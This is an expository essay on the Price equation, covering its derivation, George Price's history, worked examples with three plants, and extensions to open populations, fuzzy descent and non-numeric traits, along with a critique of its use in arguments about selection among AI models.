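# The Price equation and evolution without exact copying

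## What does the Price equation say?

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary biology that accounts for the change in a population's average value of a trait, such as height, between two times. It splits the change into a part that arises because some members leave more descendants than others and a part that arises because descendants differ from the members they came from. George Price published it in the early 1970s. Biologists have used it mostly to study social behaviour such as altruism, but none of its terms has to stand for a gene, and researchers have since applied it to epidemiology, cosmology and the study of culture.

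The equation's reach raises the question of whether things can evolve by selection if none of them is a copy of an earlier one. The question hardly arises for bacteria, which divide into near-duplicates of themselves, but it does for ideas, which people put together afresh when they learn them, and for AI models, whose developers may fine-tune an old model, train a new one on the old one's outputs, or start over with a different design. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection will shape AI systems all the same, and cited the Price equation as formal support on the grounds that it "only requires similarity between iterations", and neither copying nor reproduction. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derived the equation again for AI systems that design their own successors. How much of this the equation supports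 depends on what it contains, and the algebra is short enough to go through in full.

### Three plants and a covariance

Here, a population is any collection whose members we can list and measure. Each member has a trait value z, which is a number such as a height, a weight, or a model's error rate. Each also has a fitness w, which is its number of descendants in the next population.

Suppose three plants have heights 1, 2 and 3. The shortest leaves no offspring, the middle one leaves one, and the tallest leaves two. Average height is 2, and average fitness, measured as number of offspring, is 1. Taller plants left more offspring, and the covariance between height and fitness measures this association.

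To get it, start with a single plant. Note how far its fitness lies above or below the average fitness and how far its height lies above or below the average height, and multiply the two. The short plant is 1 below average on both counts, and −1 times −1 is 1. The middle plant is average on both, which gives 0. The tall plant is 1 above on both, which gives 1 again. The covariance is the average of these products, 2/3 or about 0.667. If the short plants had left more offspring the products would have come out negative, and with no pattern either way they would have roughly cancelled. (Anyone checking this in a spreadsheet may get 1.0, because many programs divide by one less than the number of cases, a correction for samples. The three plants here are the whole population, so the divisor is 3.)

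A shorter way to calculate the covariance is to multiply each plant's fitness by its height, average the results, and subtract average fitness times average height. For the plants, that is (0 + 2 + 6)/3 minus 1 × 2, which is again 0.667. The derivation below uses this second form of the covariance.

### George Price

Price (1922–1975) took a doctorate in chemistry at the University of Chicago, did uranium analysis for the Manhattan Project, tried journalism, and spent the mid-1960s at IBM. *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995) puts his career in the field at about seven years. It began in 1967, when Price quit IBM at 44 and moved to London to study evolutionary biology, living on his savings. The Galton Laboratory at University College London then gave him a place to work. Toward the end he became intensely religious and gave everything he owned to homeless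 alcoholics. He took his own life in 1975.

Price (1970) published the first version of the equation in a terse *Nature* note, "Selection and Covariance". It describes how a gene's frequency changes from one generation to the next. The change equals the covariance between the gene's frequency in each parent and the number of successful gametes that parent produces (eggs or sperm that go on to form offspring), divided by the average number of such gametes. The derivation also includes a second term, for any difference between the genes in a parent and the genes in its successful gametes, but Price set it aside because it should average out to zero when genes are shuffled into gametes at random.

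Price already used an example from outside genetics in that note. Suppose students' chances of passing a course depend on their IQ. The covariance formula then gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who finish, provided the course does not change anyone's IQ. If it does, the second term is also needed. In 1972, as Gardner (2020) describes in *Price's equation made clear*, Price generalised the equation to cover every kind of evolutionary change, with uses both in biology and outside it. He also applied it to selection within and among groups. He hoped for a general mathematical theory of selection, and set out this ambition in *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), a manuscript published only after his death.

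Hardly anyone noticed the Price equation at first. The biologist W. D. Hamilton, whose papers on altruism had drawn Price into the subject, had to help get the 1970 note into print. He then taught the method to students, most of whom did not see its usefulness. Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, date its real start as a modelling tool to the early 1980s, when Jon Seger, then a doctoral student at Harvard, used it to work out how relatedness affects the evolution of altruism.

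### The derivation

There are N ancestors, numbered from 1 to N. Ancestor i has trait value zᵢ and leaves wᵢ descendants, whose average trait value is zᵢ′. The average difference between ancestor i's descendants and ancestor i is Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ. E(…) means the average of the quantity in brackets over all N ancestors.

Start with the average of the descendants. The wᵢ descendants of ancestor i have trait values that add up to wᵢ times zᵢ′. Add these sums over all the ancestors, divide by the number of descendants, which is N × mean w, and the N's cancel:

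mean z of descendants = E(wz′) / mean w

The change in the average is this figure less the average of the ancestors:

change in mean z = E(wz′) / mean w − mean z

By definition z′ is z + Δz. Put that in and multiply out:

change in mean z = E(wz) / mean w + E(wΔz) / mean w − mean z

Now collect the two pieces that have no Δz in them over a common denominator:

change in mean z = [E(wz) − mean w × mean z] / mean w + E(wΔz) / mean w

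The square bracket is the average of the products less the product of the averages, in other words the covariance. So:

**change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(wΔz) / mean w**

That is the full Price equation, which other authors write in slightly different but equivalent forms. Frank multiplies both sides by mean w. Gardner measures fitness as an ancestor's share of the later population divided by its share of the earlier one, so the average fitness is 1 and the denominators disappear.

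Every step used a definition or school algebra, so Gardner calls the result an identity, a way of expressing change rather than a prediction of what change will happen. The population must leave at least one descendant, since otherwise there is no later average. An ancestor with no descendants has no natural Δz, but any number will do because it is multiplied by a fitness of zero. Price's note sets the difference to zero.

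### Reading the two terms

The covariance part, Cov(w, z)/mean w, is the selection term. It is the change that differences in fitness alone would produce if each ancestor's descendants had the ancestor's own trait value on average. It is positive when members with high trait values leave more descendants than members with low ones.

The transmission term, E(wΔz)/mean w, is the average gap between each ancestor and its own descendants, weighted by the number of descendants. A gap counts a hundred times as much for an ancestor with two hundred descendants as the same gap does for an ancestor with two. This term includes the effects of mutation, changes in growing conditions, and any deliberate redesign.

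Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, also shows the split without covariance, by comparing three averages. The first is the average trait value of the ancestors. The second uses the same ancestral values but weights each ancestor by the number of descendants it left. The third is the average trait value of the descendants. The change from the first average to the second is selection, and the change from the second to the third is transmission. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* presents the same split as a case of the product rule from calculus. An average is a sum of frequencies times values, so it can change because the frequencies change or because the values do.

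Back to the plants, now with the heights of their offspring filled in.

| Plant | Height (z) | Offspring (w) | Offspring heights | Their average (z′) | Δz | wΔz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 and 2.7 | 2.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Average fitness is 1, so the selection term is the covariance from before, +0.667. The transmission term is the average of the last column, −0.8 divided by 3, or −0.267. Their sum is +0.4.

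Averaging the offspring directly gives the same result. Their heights are 2.0, 2.5 and 2.7, which average 2.4, or 0.4 more than the parents' average of 2. Mann's imaginary average, for one plant of height 2 and two of height 3, is 2.667. The average therefore rises by 0.667 to this imaginary value and then falls by 0.267 to the real one.

The tall plant's offspring were shorter than it was, which cancelled two fifths of the increase in average height that selection would otherwise have produced. If they had been even shorter, say 1.9 and 2.1, the transmission term would have been −0.667 and the average height would not have changed. The selection term would still have been +0.667, because it depends only on the parents' heights and how many offspring each had. A population can therefore be under strong selection for height without getting taller.

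Mann's example involves no reproduction. A grocer has three apples, of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a shopper takes the best. The average quality goes from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket, so the selection term is +0.4. Each apple counts as its own descendant, so if the shopper first squeezes all three and lowers the quality of each by 0.05, the transmission term is −0.05 and the total change is +0.35. Because the shopper takes only one apple in three, mean fitness w is 1/3. The raw covariance between fitness and quality is 0.133, which has to be divided by mean w to give the selection term of +0.4.

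### What is inside the selection term

Price noticed that the covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the straight line that best fits a plot of fitness against trait value, with one dot per member. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the plants, the slope is 1 (one extra unit of height goes with one extra offspring) and the variance is 0.667.

If either the slope or the variance is zero, so is the selection term. Price recommended that anyone with a theory of why deer shed their antlers every year, or why dolphins play, imagine the scatter of dots and consider whether the slope would be noticeably different from zero. The slope times the variance gives the selection term exactly, however badly the line fits the dots. Gardner stresses this because a number of authors have wrongly read the equation as assuming a straight-line relation between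 trait and fitness.

A slope of 2 and half the variance would also give a covariance of 0.667. This ambiguity may be what bothered Price in 1973. Grodwohl and Parker found in his letters that he told Hamilton that year the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population.

The selection term has two other limits that matter when it is used outside biology. First, it measures an association that need not be causal. In one of Price's examples, a prospector picks out pieces of a mineral by the gold visible in them. If silver tends to occur with the gold, the silver content of the pile also rises, and the selection term for silver is positive, though the prospector never saw any silver. Second, luck can also produce a covariance. If the tall plant happened to stand in the one patch that got rain, the arithmetic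 would be the same. Gardner's remedy is to use expected fitness instead of the actual number of descendants, which removes the effect of luck but requires knowing how many descendants to expect.

The other limit is that the selection term describes only the change in an average. If the three plants leave 0, 3 and 0 offspring, all of height 2, selection is drastic, but the mean height is still 2 and the covariance of fitness with height is zero. Mann gets round this by using the squared distance from the average height as the trait value, which is 1, 0 and 1 for the three plants. The average squared distance falls from 0.667 to 0, and the selection term accounts for the whole change. Traits that aren't naturally numerical, such as colour, are usually treated in a similar way. Each member is scored 1 if it is red and 0 if not, so the average is the proportion of reds.

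### When the covariance is enough

Many accounts give only the short form, in which the change in mean z equals Cov(w, z)/mean w. Price wrote in 1970 that it seemed surprising nobody had recognised such a simple relation before. Only Price found the full equation, but according to Frank, Alan Robertson and C. C. Li had already found the short form independently, in 1966 and 1967.

The short form is the full equation with the transmission term set to zero. For the plants, it gives +0.667, but the correct answer is +0.4, so the term can't always be dropped. Exact copying is enough to justify dropping it, since every Δz is then zero, but the short form only requires the fitness-weighted average of the Δz values to be zero. If the tall plant's offspring had been 2.9 and 3.1, neither would have matched its parent, but their average would have been 3 and the short form would have been exactly right.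 Copying errors affect the result when they lean in one direction, but not when they scatter evenly around the ancestor. For gene frequencies, we can expect an even scatter because the cell division that makes eggs and sperm normally gives each of a parent's two gene copies an equal chance of being passed on. There is no such guarantee for height, or for the error rate of an AI model whose developers were trying to lower it.

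Fitness is also a number, so it can be the trait in the equation. Replacing z with w gives the covariance of fitness with itself, which is its variance and can't be negative. Under the short form, average fitness therefore never falls. This is the usual reading of what the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1930 called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. (Another 1972 paper by Price showed that Fisher had meant something narrower, the part of the change that selection causes while the environment stays fixed.) If the plants' offspring inherited their parents' fitness exactly, one offspring would have a fitness of 1 and two would have a fitness of 2, and the average would rise from 1 to 1.667. Once the transmission term is included, average fitness can fall. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* first uses the equation to show that, in its model, average fitness is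 sure to increase only when mutation rates are very low.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Most people who extend natural selection to new territory begin from a list of conditions and reach the equation later, if at all. The standard list comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, Darwin's scheme comes down to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
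2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (fitness differences).
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations (fitness is heritable).

Lewontin wrote that a population will undergo evolutionary change while these conditions hold. He stressed that they don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it could be genetic or cultural. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates undergo selection even when they have more broth than they can use.

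The third principle, that fitness must be heritable, turned out to be too strict. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that a trait can evolve even if fitness is not heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if everyone in it has the same number of children. Lewontin's later wording, now in general use, requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Hendrycks calls this condition "retention", meaning that later versions of a thing tend to resemble earlier ones, and argues that AI systems meet it along with the other two.

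A population can meet all the conditions on a list like Lewontin's and still not evolve, as an example constructed by Godfrey-Smith shows. Three individuals have trait value 1 and three have trait value 2. Five of the six each leave a single offspring identical to themselves. The sixth, one of the 2s, leaves seven: four 2s and three 1s. This population meets Lewontin's conditions, because the individuals vary, the 2s have more offspring on average than the 1s, and the offspring of 2s have higher values on average than the offspring of 1s. But the next generation has six 1s and six 2s, so the population has doubled in size while the proportions have stayed the same.

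In the Price equation for this case, average fitness is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the selection term is +0.25. The prolific individual's seven offspring average 1.571 against its own value of 2, which makes the transmission term −0.25. The two terms sum to zero, as they should. The equation is an identity, so it holds for every population, but it doesn't predict whether the average will rise or fall.

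Godfrey-Smith still treats the recipe as an approximation that mostly works. He thinks that stating it in words lets us require that differences in the trait help *cause* the differences in reproduction, which the formula can't express. In the prospector example, the gold meets this requirement but the silver doesn't.

Hendrycks writes that the Price equation formally justifies each of the three conditions. The claim has some merit for variation and fitness differences, because the selection term is a slope times a variance and is zero if either is zero. It is weaker for resemblance. The equation includes the difference between ancestors and their descendants, but the derivation doesn't require that difference to be small.

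## What must ancestors and descendants have in common for the equation to hold?

The Price equation holds even if descendants don't resemble their ancestors at all. Hendrycks is right that it needs neither copying nor reproduction, but wrong to claim, in discussing how ideas pass from one generation to the next without chromosomes, that it "only requires similarity between iterations" (citing Godfrey-Smith 2000).

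The three plants prove this. Suppose the parents still have heights of 1, 2 and 3 and produce 0, 1 and 2 offspring, but every offspring grows to a height of 2, whichever plant it came from. The selection term is still +0.667, since it depends only on the parents. The middle plant's offspring matches its parent and the tall plant's two are each 1 shorter than theirs, so the transmission term is −2/3, or −0.667. The two terms sum to zero, which matches the unchanged average height of 2.

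If every offspring instead grows to 5, the middle plant's offspring is 3 taller than its parent and the tall plant's two are each 2 taller, so the transmission term is 7/3, or +2.333. Adding the +0.667 gives +3, the correct rise from 2 to 5. In both cases a parent's height is unrelated to its offspring's. The equation also holds when family likeness is reversed, so that the middle plant has an offspring of height 3 and the tall plant has two of height 1. The terms are then +0.667 and −1, which add up to the correct fall of 0.333 in the average.

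Descendants need not resemble their ancestors for the equation to hold, because it groups the later population by ancestry. Mann describes a 160 cm individual whose child, through a mutation, grows to 170 cm. The child counts as a descendant of the 160 cm group, even if it perfectly resembles the members of an existing 170 cm group. The extra 10 cm goes into the transmission term, which has no upper limit.

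*Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) applies the equation to chemistry and lists four requirements for using it: an ancestor population, a descendant population, the trait value of each member of both, and a mapping from each descendant to one ancestor. The mapping is the descent relation, which determines which later members we trace to which earlier ones. Gardner starts from a mapping between two "aggregates" and merely calls them parents and offspring. Frank (2012) writes more bluntly in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the assignment of descendants to ancestors "can be entirely arbitrary".

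Hendrycks's slip matters even though it makes the equation sound more demanding than it is. If similarity isn't needed, AI models meet the requirements even more easily, but so does any pair of lists of numbers with arrows drawn between them. Meeting the requirements is therefore no evidence that selection is shaping anything. Similarity matters for a different claim, that selection has a lasting effect, which depends on how similar descendants are to their ancestors.

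### Price's general definition of selection

Price meant the idea to be this broad. He wrote "The Nature of Selection" in about 1971, and Frank found it among Hamilton's papers while writing a history of Price's work and had it published in 1995. The paper contains very little mathematics. Price thought the lack of a clear idea of what selection is had held back a general theory, and he used most of the paper to supply that idea.

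The word "selection" had two meanings that seemed incompatible. In the older one, to select is to pick out some members of a set, as when a shopper takes seven apples from a box of twelve. In Darwin's natural selection, offspring are new individuals rather than a subset of their parents, and nobody does the picking, as Alfred Russel Wallace pointed out to Darwin in an 1866 letter. Price connected the two meanings with an example. Several flasks hold the same kind of solution at different concentrations, and a chemist pours some from each into a separate beaker. If the chemist pours more from the strong flasks than from the weak ones, the beakers taken together will have a higher average concentration than the flasks had, even though no individual solution's concentration has changed.

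Price then described every case of selection as an earlier set of "packages" and a later set that corresponds to it one for one. An apple left in the box corresponds to an empty package. When someone takes one book from a bookcase, the later set is one package with a book in it and many empty ones. An animal with five young corresponds to one package that holds all five.

The later package may consist wholly or partly of the same material as the earlier one, derive directly from it, contain replicas of all or part of it, or have "some other special close relation" to it. Replication is therefore not required. Selection with respect to a property is any process that produces such a corresponding set in which the amounts are "non-randomly related" to the property's earlier values. The definition sets no condition on the later values, and Price explicitly allowed them to differ from the earlier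 ones.

Price's definition of selection is stricter than the equation in one respect, because it excludes random selection. He remarked that any housewife would object if she bought "Selected Eggs" and then learned that someone had selected them at random. Luck alone can produce a covariance, so calculating one does not show that there was selection in Price's sense.

One of his examples is recrystallisation, in which impure and irregular crystals dissolve while pure, well-formed ones grow. Another is burial, which favours stones, pottery and teeth, and leaves archaeologists with far more jawbones than a living population of hominids would have had. He also mentions the rise of Macedonia and Rome, the fortunes of firms and their products, and competing scientific hypotheses tested by experiment.

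Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition* shows how the requirements of the two terms differ. The earlier set is the sketches shown at the Hartmann exhibition of 1874, and the later set is the music Mussorgsky wrote about them. The amount for each sketch is the number of bars he wrote about it, often zero. Price suggested that if someone could score the sketches for mood, we could measure how strongly Mussorgsky selected for gloomy ones. This selection term requires only the moods of the sketches and the numbers of bars. The transmission term would require a scale of gloom that applies to both drawings and piano music, and without one the total change has no meaning.

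Price hoped the definition would support a general theory of selection, much as Ralph Hartley's 1928 definition of information had supported Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication in 1948. Hartley's definition left out what messages mean. Price likewise wanted to leave preferences and decisions out of selection, so that one theory could cover breeding, markets and chemical reactions. He advised anyone who took this up to learn the complications of biology first and then work on abstract populations, treated as points that spread out, vanish and multiply in a space of properties.

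Price posed two problems for a general theory of selection. The first is that selection uses up the variation it needs, so some process has to keep producing more. That process lets intense selection build up order quickly, but it wears away existing order where selection is weak. The second problem came from Hamilton, who had wondered how much the complexity of life owes to cracked continents, tides and changeable weather. Price wanted to know whether all sources of variation drive selection equally well. He solved neither problem. Frank's note to the published manuscript describes it as an argument that a general theory is needed and a sketch of some of its possible properties.

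### Several ancestors, or none

The equation as derived so far requires each descendant to have exactly one ancestor, but most animals have two. Price handled this by counting genes and adding eggs and sperm as an intermediate step. In his example, six domestic fowl carry twelve gene copies at one position in the genome, and seven of the twelve are of a type called G. The birds conceive nine chicks and contribute eighteen copies to them, nine of them G, so the share of G drops from 58% to 50%. Each successful egg or sperm comes from only one parent, so this step fits the one-to-one pattern. The eggs and sperm then pair up to form chicks, which rearranges the copies without changing the number of each type. Two of the chicks die before hatching, and this second round of selection lowers the share of G by another seven points.

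For traits like height, Frank instead credits each ancestor with a fraction of the descendant. Suppose the plants of height 2 and 3 cross and produce a single seedling that grows to 2.5. Each parent then has half a descendant. The seedling is 0.5 taller than one parent and 0.5 shorter than the other, and these differences cancel because the parents get equal credit.

Fractions don't help with a descendant that has no ancestor in the population, such as an immigrant or an idea invented from scratch. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* restricts itself to closed populations partly for this reason. It explains that an ecologist who counts individuals can add a term for arrivals, but the Price equation depends on tracing descendants to ancestors.

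Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, solved the problem by counting links. Any ancestor may have links to any number of descendants, and any descendant to any number of ancestors, including none. Let a be the number of links that an ancestor has to the later population and d the number that a descendant has to the earlier one. With the counts divided by their averages, the formula, which LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, restates and extends, is:

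**change in mean z = Cov(a, z) / mean a + average of (z′ − z) over all links − Cov(d, z′) / mean d**

The first term is the familiar selection term, with links counted instead of offspring. The second is the average difference in trait value between linked ancestors and descendants. The third term is new and compares descendants with one another. It raises the total when descendants with high trait values have fewer links to ancestors than other descendants.

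An example shows where the three terms come from. Give the plants their original offspring, of heights 2.0, 2.5 and 2.7, and let a seed blow in from elsewhere and grow to 4.0. Four averages are involved:

1. The average height of the ancestors is 2.
2. Counting each ancestor once for every link it has gives 2.667.
3. The average height of the descendants, counted once for every link they have, is 2.4. This leaves out the stranger, which has no links.
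4. The plain average of all four descendants is 2.8.

Each term in the formula corresponds to one step down this list. Selection contributes +0.667, the differences along the links contribute −0.267, and putting the stranger back into the average contributes +0.4, for a total of +0.8.

If every descendant has the same number of links, as when each has two parents, the last two averages are equal and the third term is zero. With one link each, the formula reduces to the ordinary Price equation. The third term matters when the number of ancestors varies among descendants, as it does with migration and, as LaGatta notes of later work on the formula, in species that reproduce both sexually and asexually.

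Frank offers a simpler version. If a fraction p of the descendants have no ancestor, he multiplies the ordinary Price equation by 1 − p, then adds p times the difference between the newcomers' average and the ancestors' average. Here p is a quarter. The selection term becomes +0.5, the transmission term −0.2, and the newcomer's contribution a quarter of 4 − 2, or +0.5. The total is still +0.8, but the amount attributed to selection has fallen from 0.667 to 0.5, though the plants are the same. Frank in effect compares the newcomer with the parents, while Kerr and Godfrey-Smith compare it with the other seedlings. Both formulas are exact, so anyone reporting the amount of selection in an open population also has to say which one they used.

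The equation can compare two populations even when neither descends from the other. Frank describes how Fox and Kerr adapted the method to compare two ecosystems by adding up what each species contributes to the functioning of its site. The method links a species present at both sites to itself. It counts species found only at the first site as losses and species found only at the second as gains.

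### Partial descent

A link between an ancestor and a descendant is either present or absent. Influence between people is usually a matter of degree, and it runs in both directions. Two colleagues may each pick up habits from the other, so that each is both an ancestor and a descendant. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) handles both complications with fuzzy sets, which can have partial members. Every measurement gets one number between 0 and 1 for how far it counts as a source and another for how far it counts as an outcome. Every pair of measurements also gets a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly one depends on the other.

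A source's fitness is its average strength of connection to the outcomes, scaled so that mean fitness is 1. Each outcome also gets a predicted value, which is a weighted sum of the values of its sources. The result looks much like the original:

**change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + average of (actual − predicted value) over all outcomes**

A mammal has a connection of strength 0.5 to each parent. A honeybee daughter also has 0.5 to each, but a son has 1 to his mother and 0 to his father, because male bees receive their whole genome from the mother. The same scheme covers learning within one animal, with its past actions as the sources and its present actions as the outcomes. The influence of older actions fades, and actions that brought a reward have stronger connections. Borgstede also treats evaporation as selection. The fastest particles in a liquid are the most likely to escape from the surface,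 and they take their energy with them, so energy and fitness have a negative covariance and the liquid cools.

This generality makes the second term harder to interpret, as the four seedlings show. The weights behind a prediction need not add up to one. The stranger has no connections, so its predicted height is 0, and to compensate, the other three seedlings get predictions a third higher than their parents' heights. The prediction errors average +0.133, which equals the sum of Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's second and third terms. Adding the selection term of +0.667 gives the correct total, +0.8. But a seedling's unknown parentage is no reason to predict a height of zero. In cases like this one, the second term makes the total correct but does not measure how much descendants differ from their ancestors.

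Borgstede concedes that the strength of one person's influence on another will often be hard to measure. The formula holds for any strengths we put in, provided they aren't all zero, so we can't use it to find the correct ones.

### Traits that are not numbers

So far the trait has had to be a number. Mann asks what happens when the trait is a colour. A shop has equal numbers of red, green and blue balls, and a child takes all the red ones. This is clearly selection on colour, but numbering the colours doesn't capture it. If red is 0, green is 1 and blue is 2, the average of the balls taken is lower than the average of the original stock. If the numbering is reversed, it is higher. If green is 0, red is 1 and blue is 2, the two averages are equal.

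The usual 0-or-1 scoring avoids this problem, but it needs a separate equation for each colour. Mann instead writes each colour as a list with a single 1: red is (1, 0, 0), green is (0, 1, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1). The average of these lists over a population gives the proportion of each colour, so it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the shop and (1, 0, 0) in the child's hands. The Price equation works on such lists entry by entry. The selection term is (+2/3, −1/3, −1/3), so red gained two thirds of the population and the other colours lost a third each.

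If half of the chosen balls then turn green, the transmission term is (−1/2, +1/2, 0). The total is (+1/6, +1/6, −1/3), so green ends up more common than at the start even though the child took no green balls. Mann acknowledges that the method is closely related to scoring the colours separately. Its advantage is that one equation describes a whole distribution. The method also works for heights if we sort them into bands.

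Mann also includes newcomers, using a version of the equation that has each member's share of the population in place of its fitness. A migrant is entered as a member whose earlier share was zero. If we enter the stray seed this way, with a height of 4 at both times, the selection term becomes +1.0 and the transmission term −0.2, so the seed's arrival now counts entirely as selection. The same four seedlings have therefore produced three different selection terms, +0.667, +0.5 and +1.0.

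### Choosing who descends from whom

Even with the formula fixed and no strangers in the population, the selection term depends on the descent relation. Suppose the gardener has lost the labels for the original plants and their three offspring. The table gives the ordinary Price equation for the true parentage and three wrong guesses.

| Descent relation | Selection term | Transmission term | Total |
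|---|---|---|---|
| True parentage | +0.667 | −0.267 | +0.4 |
| All three offspring traced to the short plant | −1.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| All three offspring traced to the tall plant | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Each offspring traced equally to all three plants | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The total change is the difference between the ancestors' average and the descendants' average, so it doesn't depend on who descends from whom. The same measurements fit selection for height, selection against height and no selection equally well. A mistake in the pedigree moves change from one term to the other without altering the sum, so the equation can't be used to check the descent relation, which is an input.

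The gardener could settle the matter for plants with a genetic test, but it is harder to say what would settle it for an idea or an AI model. Hendrycks counts as retention cases where developers customise an earlier model, where a new model imitates an old one's behaviour, and even where developers train a model from scratch but reuse a successful architecture or dataset. Each of these criteria links ancestors to descendants differently, so one model could easily have three different fitnesses.

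The loosest reading would link every new model to every earlier one, because each has had some influence on the field. If the links are equally strong, this is the case in the last row of the table. Every earlier model then has the same fitness, so the selection term is zero, regardless of how strongly the models competed. To find any selection among AI models, researchers first have to argue, using evidence of how developers built a new model, that it descends more from some predecessors than from others.

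## How much resemblance does selection need to have a lasting effect?

Once researchers know which descendants belong to which ancestors, they usually measure resemblance with the resemblance slope, b, the share of an ancestor's departure from the average that reappears in its descendants. If b is 0.6, a plant 10 cm taller than average has offspring that are on average 6 cm taller than average. The effect of selection over one generation is proportional to b, but over many generations it also depends on the value that descendants fall back toward, so two populations with the same b can end up with very different averages.

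### The breeder's equation

Suppose the descendants of ancestor i have an average trait value of

zᵢ′ = mean z + b(zᵢ − mean z)

where mean z is the ancestors' average. To get the average of all the descendants, weight each ancestor by its fitness. The weighted average of zᵢ − mean z is the selection term, because it measures how far the weighting moves the ancestors' average. If we call the selection term S, the descendants' average is mean z + bS, and so:

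**change in mean z = bS**

The full Price equation gives the same answer. Descendants lose a share 1 − b of their ancestor's departure from the average, so the transmission term is −(1 − b)S. Adding the selection term, S, gives bS.

Plant and animal breeders call this the breeder's equation and write it R = h²S, where R is the response to selection and h² is the heritability. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists it among the results that follow from Price's equation. If a breeder saves seed only from plants that average 10 cm above the rest of the field, and their offspring average 4 cm above it, b is 0.4.

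For the three plants, S is 0.667. With b = 1, the offspring match their parents and the average height rises by 0.667. With b = 0.6, the tall plant's offspring average 2.6 and the middle plant's offspring is 2.0, as in the original example, so the average rises by 0.4. With b = 0, every offspring grows to 2, as in an earlier example, so the average does not rise.

For plant height, b is usually below 1 because height depends on soil and weather as well as genes. *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) divides a trait into a part predicted from an individual's alleles (its variants of each gene) and a remainder. The share of the selective change that passes to the offspring is the variance of the predicted part divided by the variance of the whole trait. This ratio works less well as a predictor when one allele masks another. *Quantitative Genetics of Genomic Imprinting* shows that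 the response to selection is then smaller than the breeder's equation predicts.

A positive slope also doesn't prove that parents passed anything on. Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes genetically identical individuals living along a gradient of resources. Those at the rich end grow taller and have more offspring, which settle nearby and grow tall as well. Height varies, correlates with fitness and runs in families, but only because families share a location. Bourrat therefore denies that this is natural selection.

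### Fixed and moving baselines

The breeder's equation covers one generation. To apply it to the next, we need to know the baseline, the value that descendants fall back toward. So far the baseline has been the current average, which rises as the population evolves. It could instead be fixed, as it might be if people who half remember a story rebuild it around the version they find most natural.

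With a moving baseline and the same S every generation, each generation adds another bS. Nothing in the arithmetic stops the climb.

With a fixed baseline, let D be the distance of the population's average above it. Selection raises the average of the parents, weighted by fitness, to D + S above the baseline. Their descendants keep a share b of that whole distance, so the next value of D is b(D + S). Starting from zero, D is bS after one generation, (b + b²)S after two, and (b + b² + b³)S after three. Each addition is smaller than the one before, and the total approaches a limit:

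**greatest gain = bS/(1 − b)**

The table gives the gain in average height when S is 0.667 in every generation.

| Generation | Moving baseline, b = 0.1 | Moving baseline, b = 0.6 | Fixed baseline, b = 0.6 | Fixed baseline, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 3.91 |
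| Limit | none | none | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The two populations with b = 0.6 are still identical after one generation of selection. The population with b = 0.1 and a moving baseline passes the limit of 1.0 after 15 generations and the limit of 6.0 after 90, even though it looks the least promising.

The difference comes from how often imperfect resemblance reduces a gain. With a moving baseline, the gain from each round of selection loses a share 1 − b only once, and the rest becomes part of the baseline. With a fixed baseline, the population loses that share of its accumulated gain every generation, so when b is 0.6, only 13% of a gain is left after four generations. At the limit, selection still adds 0.667 per generation, but the transmission term removes the same amount. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this kind of situation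 as a balance between "selective improvement and transmission decay".

Stopping selection would show which kind of baseline a population has. The average would stay where it was if the baseline were moving, but if it were fixed, a gain of 1.0 would shrink to 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.22.

Breeding comes close to the moving baseline. The part of a tall plant's height that its offspring fail to inherit is mostly the part it owed to good soil. The alleles it passed on are still there in the next generation, and they don't drift back to their old frequencies because the breeder has gone home. (Keeping S constant also requires fresh variation. If offspring landed exactly where the formula puts them, with no scatter, the variance in height would shrink to 36% of its previous value each generation at b = 0.6.)

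Godfrey-Smith gives a version of the Price equation that covers both kinds of baseline. It fits a straight line, z′ = a + bz, to a plot of descendants' trait values against their ancestors'. The slope b can be the same in both cases, but the intercept a rises with the population when the baseline moves and stays constant when the baseline is fixed. This is a problem for Hendrycks's retention condition, because both kinds of population satisfy it but only the one with a moving baseline keeps adapting.

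The slope b can also be negative. Godfrey-Smith suggests that this may be common in culture, where children might reliably reject their parents' tastes. Selection still has an effect, because the next generation is predictable from the last. For example, with b = −1 and a fixed baseline, constant selection for height would make the average alternate indefinitely between falling by 0.667 and returning to where it started.

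### Heredity without change

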